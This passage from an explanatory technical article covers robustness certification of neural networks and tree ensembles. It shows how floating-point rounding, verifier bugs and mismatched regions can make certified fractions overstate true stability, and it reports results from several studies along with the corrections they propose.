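*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) connects partial completeness to limits on how fast a function's output can change. Its result concerns the best approximation of a function within the chosen shapes. That approximation is often easy to compute for a single layer, but for a whole network on a box-shaped region it would be the exact range of the output, which the verifier can't compute.

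Finding the exact loss is as hard as finding the true smallest margin, because adding the loss to the verifier's bound gives that margin. An upper limit on the loss is much easier to get for a single input. An attack finds a margin that the network produces, and the true minimum can't be higher than that, so the loss is at most the attack's margin minus the verifier's bound. In the toy network with the cancelling term, an attack that reaches the margin of 0.6 limits the loss to 0.6 − (−0.425) = 1.025.

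## When does the reported figure stop being a lower bound?

The proof that a certified fraction can't exceed the true one assumes that every certificate is correct. Most verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. Verifiers can also have bugs. Either problem can produce a false certificate, meaning one for an input that isn't stable.

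The reported figure exceeds the true fraction of stable inputs only if the false certificates outnumber the stable inputs that the verifier missed. Suppose a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 inputs, 5 of them falsely, and misses 100 stable ones. The true fraction is 69.5%, so the reported 60% is still below it. A tight verifier misses few stable inputs, so it takes fewer false certificates to make its figure too high. A complete verifier that finishes every input misses none, so a single false certificate is enough.

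### How rounding changes a label

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format (float32), the usual default for neural networks, keeps about seven decimal digits. The 64-bit format (float64) keeps about 16, and the 16-bit format (half precision) keeps about three.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add up two scores:

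- label A: 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 101.6
- label B: 100 + 1 = 101

A's exact score is 0.6 higher than B's, so the label should be A. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 four times, so A scores 100 and B wins. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, then rounds 101.6 to 102, and A wins.

Float32 has the same problem with larger numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) leaves it unchanged. The order of addition can also vary between machines, and even between runs on one machine. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations run by someone else, lists merged operations and changes in scheduling among the causes. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs.

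The verifier's own calculations can have rounding errors too. If it rounds a slightly negative lower bound up to a positive number, it issues a certificate it shouldn't. The usual remedy is outward rounding, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

### Rounding in tree ensembles

Comparing a stored feature with a stored threshold involves no rounding, but the verifier and the deployed tree may store different thresholds. Suppose the verifier reads a threshold as 0.7, while the deployed tree stores it in float32, which rounds it to about 0.69999999. A float64 feature value of 0.7 then goes left in the verifier but right in the deployed tree. If 0.7 is the upper end of the region, the verifier never considers the right-hand leaf.

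A verifier can also overlook a reachable leaf if it assumes the wrong rule for ties, where a feature value equals the threshold. LightGBM sends such a value left, and XGBoost sends it right. The mistake can occur when the input region ends exactly at a threshold, which is most likely with whole-number features. The resulting error can be large because the overlooked leaf may hold any value. A verifier can avoid it by reading the stored thresholds and the tie rule from the deployed model, or by counting both leaves as reachable whenever the region touches the threshold.

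Adding up the trees' scores involves rounding as well, unless the trees vote, since float32 stores whole numbers up to 2²⁴ exactly. Whatever the order, the error in a sum is at most about

(number of additions) × u × (sum of the absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in float32. For 1,000 trees with leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1, this is about 0.006. Subtracting it from the sum of worst leaves takes almost no extra computation and makes the bound valid for the rounded sum.

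### False certificates at the edge of the radius

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for inputs just inside a certified radius that get a different label from the original input. They began with linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. A computer can round this distance up, which leaves a thin layer of unsafe inputs inside the certified radius.

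On random linear classifiers with up to 100 features, the success rate levelled off at around 50%. Some attempts succeeded only because ordinary software rounded down the size of the change. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper bound on that size to be within the radius, the rate fell to around 5%. They also trained 45 linear classifiers, each to tell two MNIST digits apart. The highest success rate was 23.24% without the guaranteed bound and 0.16% with it.

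For neural networks they used only the lenient test. They found an adversarial example for each image and tried to certify a radius equal to the distance between the two. On a normally trained MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.8%. Each radius was chosen to be as hard as possible for its image, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary certificates. A fixed ε would fall this close to the decision boundary for very few images.

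Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a reliable fix, because the error grows with the number of features and operations. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier on which the attack worked even after they subtracted 0.1. Outward rounding reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero under both tests.

### Why outward rounding may not be enough

Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds contain the exact result, but the deployed network also rounds, and its result may fall outside them. In the three-digit example, a verifier that adds the small numbers first and rounds outward puts label A's score between 101 and 102, while a deployed network that adds from left to right gets 100.

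Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this can happen with any standard floating-point format if the order of addition can vary. Their proof concerns plain sums, so it applies to tree ensembles as well as networks. They also tested eight verifiers on networks altered to behave differently in different computing environments, and none covered every way those networks could behave when deployed. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the result would still apply to the exact network and not the deployed one.

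If the precision, rounding rule and order of addition are fixed and known, a verifier can follow the same steps with outward rounding so that its bounds cover the deployed result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest possible result is NP-hard when the order is unknown. But a verifier only needs a bound that covers every order, such as the error formula for tree scores. In the three-digit example, that formula allows an error of about 2, which is enough to include the score of 100. However, such bounds can become very loose in a deep network.

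### Adding error terms to the margin

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measures the resulting loss of precision for one kind of certifier. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance, and certifies an input if the margin exceeds L·ε. L is usually an overestimate, which might leave enough room for rounding errors.

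The reported figure can stop being a lower bound when the certifier assumes exact arithmetic but the network runs in floating point. Murray tested an existing certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a computer-checked proof of correctness. On each of three image classifiers, a search found 30 certificates that were false when the classifier ran in float32. The images were close to the decision boundary, and the certified radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In half precision, the radii of the false certificates were larger, between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

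The corrected check requires

computed margin − L·ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the test point, and E₁ bounds it at every other input in the region. Suppose the computed margin is 0.65 and L·ε is 0.60. If E₀ and E₁ are both 0.01, subtracting them and L·ε from the margin leaves 0.03, so the input is certified. If they are both 0.03, the result is −0.01 and the input stays uncertified. Increasing L can't replace these error terms, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are extremely close. The certifier also has to check that no number becomes too large for the format.

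The table shows the share of test inputs certified in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and used the measurements to tighten the error terms.

| Test set | Ignoring rounding | With error terms | With measured error terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
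| EMNIST, 62 characters | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 occurs because its images have a much larger Euclidean length relative to ε, and rounding errors grow with that length. Network size isn't the cause, since the 62-character network has the same hidden layers. The correction removes no certificates in float64, but it removes all of them in half precision. For example, each neuron in the CIFAR-10 network's first layer adds up 3,072 products, and u is 1/2,048 in half precision, so the error limit is larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. Many chips multiply in half precision but add in float32, which should reduce the error, but Murray's theory doesn't yet cover them.

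The corrected check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after at most about three minutes of preparation per network. Allowing for rounding weakens DeepPoly's linear bounds much more, because the allowance for each product passes through all the later layers. On CIFAR-10, allowing for most of the float32 rounding reduced DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 41.26% to 3.00%.

### How often does rounding matter?

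For ordinary float32 models at the usual ε, false certificates are probably rare. Murray searched for them on the test images of the three image classifiers, with ε between 0.141 and 0.3, and found none. An input that passes the corrected check can't have a false certificate, so the table also gives an upper limit on how many there could be. The limit is 24 of the 10,000 images on MNIST, or 9 with the measured error terms, and 13% of the images on CIFAR-10.

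One argument for taking rounding seriously is that people want certificates for the cases that a search might miss. Someone who controls the weights can also make rounding errors much larger. Murray altered the three classifiers so that the errors grew about a millionfold while the exact margins barely changed. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the exact certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

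Whether a verifier should allow for rounding depends on where the model came from and how it will run. If the developers trained the model themselves and run it in float32, ignoring rounding is unlikely to change the certified fraction noticeably. If the model comes from an untrusted source or runs in half precision, a proof about exact arithmetic is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it runs.

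### Verifier bugs

A programming error can produce false certificates far from the decision boundary, and it is hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most difficult inputs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by training small networks to mislabel inputs chosen in advance. They also train the networks to withstand attacks elsewhere in the region, so that a verifier's initial attack is unlikely to find the planted counterexample. Their benchmark has 26 networks and 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. It also includes regions without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every proof is wrong.

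The benchmark exposed false proofs by three of the four verifiers tested: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all nine regions safe when they split on activations. The cause was a bug in a software library that both tools used, which assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages, never overlap. The developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown.

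If two verifiers share code, their agreement is weak evidence that a certificate is correct. Pooling certificates from several verifiers is also risky, since one faulty tool can add false certificates to the total.

Such tests can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every SoundnessBench instance in the 2025 contest had a counterexample, so any tool that claimed a proof probably had a bug. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN.

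### Checking proofs and deployed code

Some verifiers write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A bug in the verifier then matters only if the checker accepts a bad proof. Zhou and colleagues point out that such proofs are tied to a particular verifier, so they don't help test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs in the contest as a long-term goal. A checked proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding.

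Murray's theory has a computer-checked proof, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without one.

The most direct remedy is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes translating the network into a program, usually in C, and giving it to a software verifier. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't specify enough of the arithmetic for this. The method also works only on small networks so far. Murray notes that the largest network in the paper's benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, and that the verifiers solved few of the instances.

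Developers can also make the deployed computation reproducible by fixing the order of operations. This gives the verifier a definite calculation to analyse, but according to *TAO* it slows the computation and takes considerable engineering work.

### A certificate for the wrong region

Even with exact arithmetic and bug-free code, a certificate covers only the region it was computed for. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels by more than ε, which puts the rotated image outside a certified l-infinity ball of radius ε. If a classifier is stable on 90% of images within the ball but on only 50% under small rotations, a certified fraction of 80% is a valid lower bound for the ball but overstates stability under rotations.

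Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, partly because an attacker may have altered the input before it reaches the verifier. Suppose the toy network's features can be negative and an attacker changes (0.5, 0.4) to (0.5, −0.4). The network now returns label B with a margin of 0.8, and a verifier correctly certifies that label for ε = 0.1, even though the attack produced it.

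Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certified radii to rule out places to search, and recommend showing the radii only to trusted users. They worry that the word "guaranteed" may lead people to neglect other security measures. Certificates against small input changes don't protect against model theft or hidden behaviours planted during training.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification for norm balls, which include the l-infinity ball. They acknowledge that real attackers needn't stay within such a ball, but consider stability there a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A ball is also easy to define, whereas no one has formally defined which images mean the same thing to a person. A certificate also holds against attacks not yet invented, which ends the cycle of new attacks and defences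 within the ball.

The two papers agree on what a certificate proves. The minimum-requirement argument supports rejecting a model that fails on tiny changes, but it doesn't show that a model that passes is secure. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label can't change if the attacker is confined to the certified region. The same holds for non-malicious errors. If each feature comes from a sensor accurate to within ε, a certificate at the measured values proves that perfect sensors would have led to the same label.
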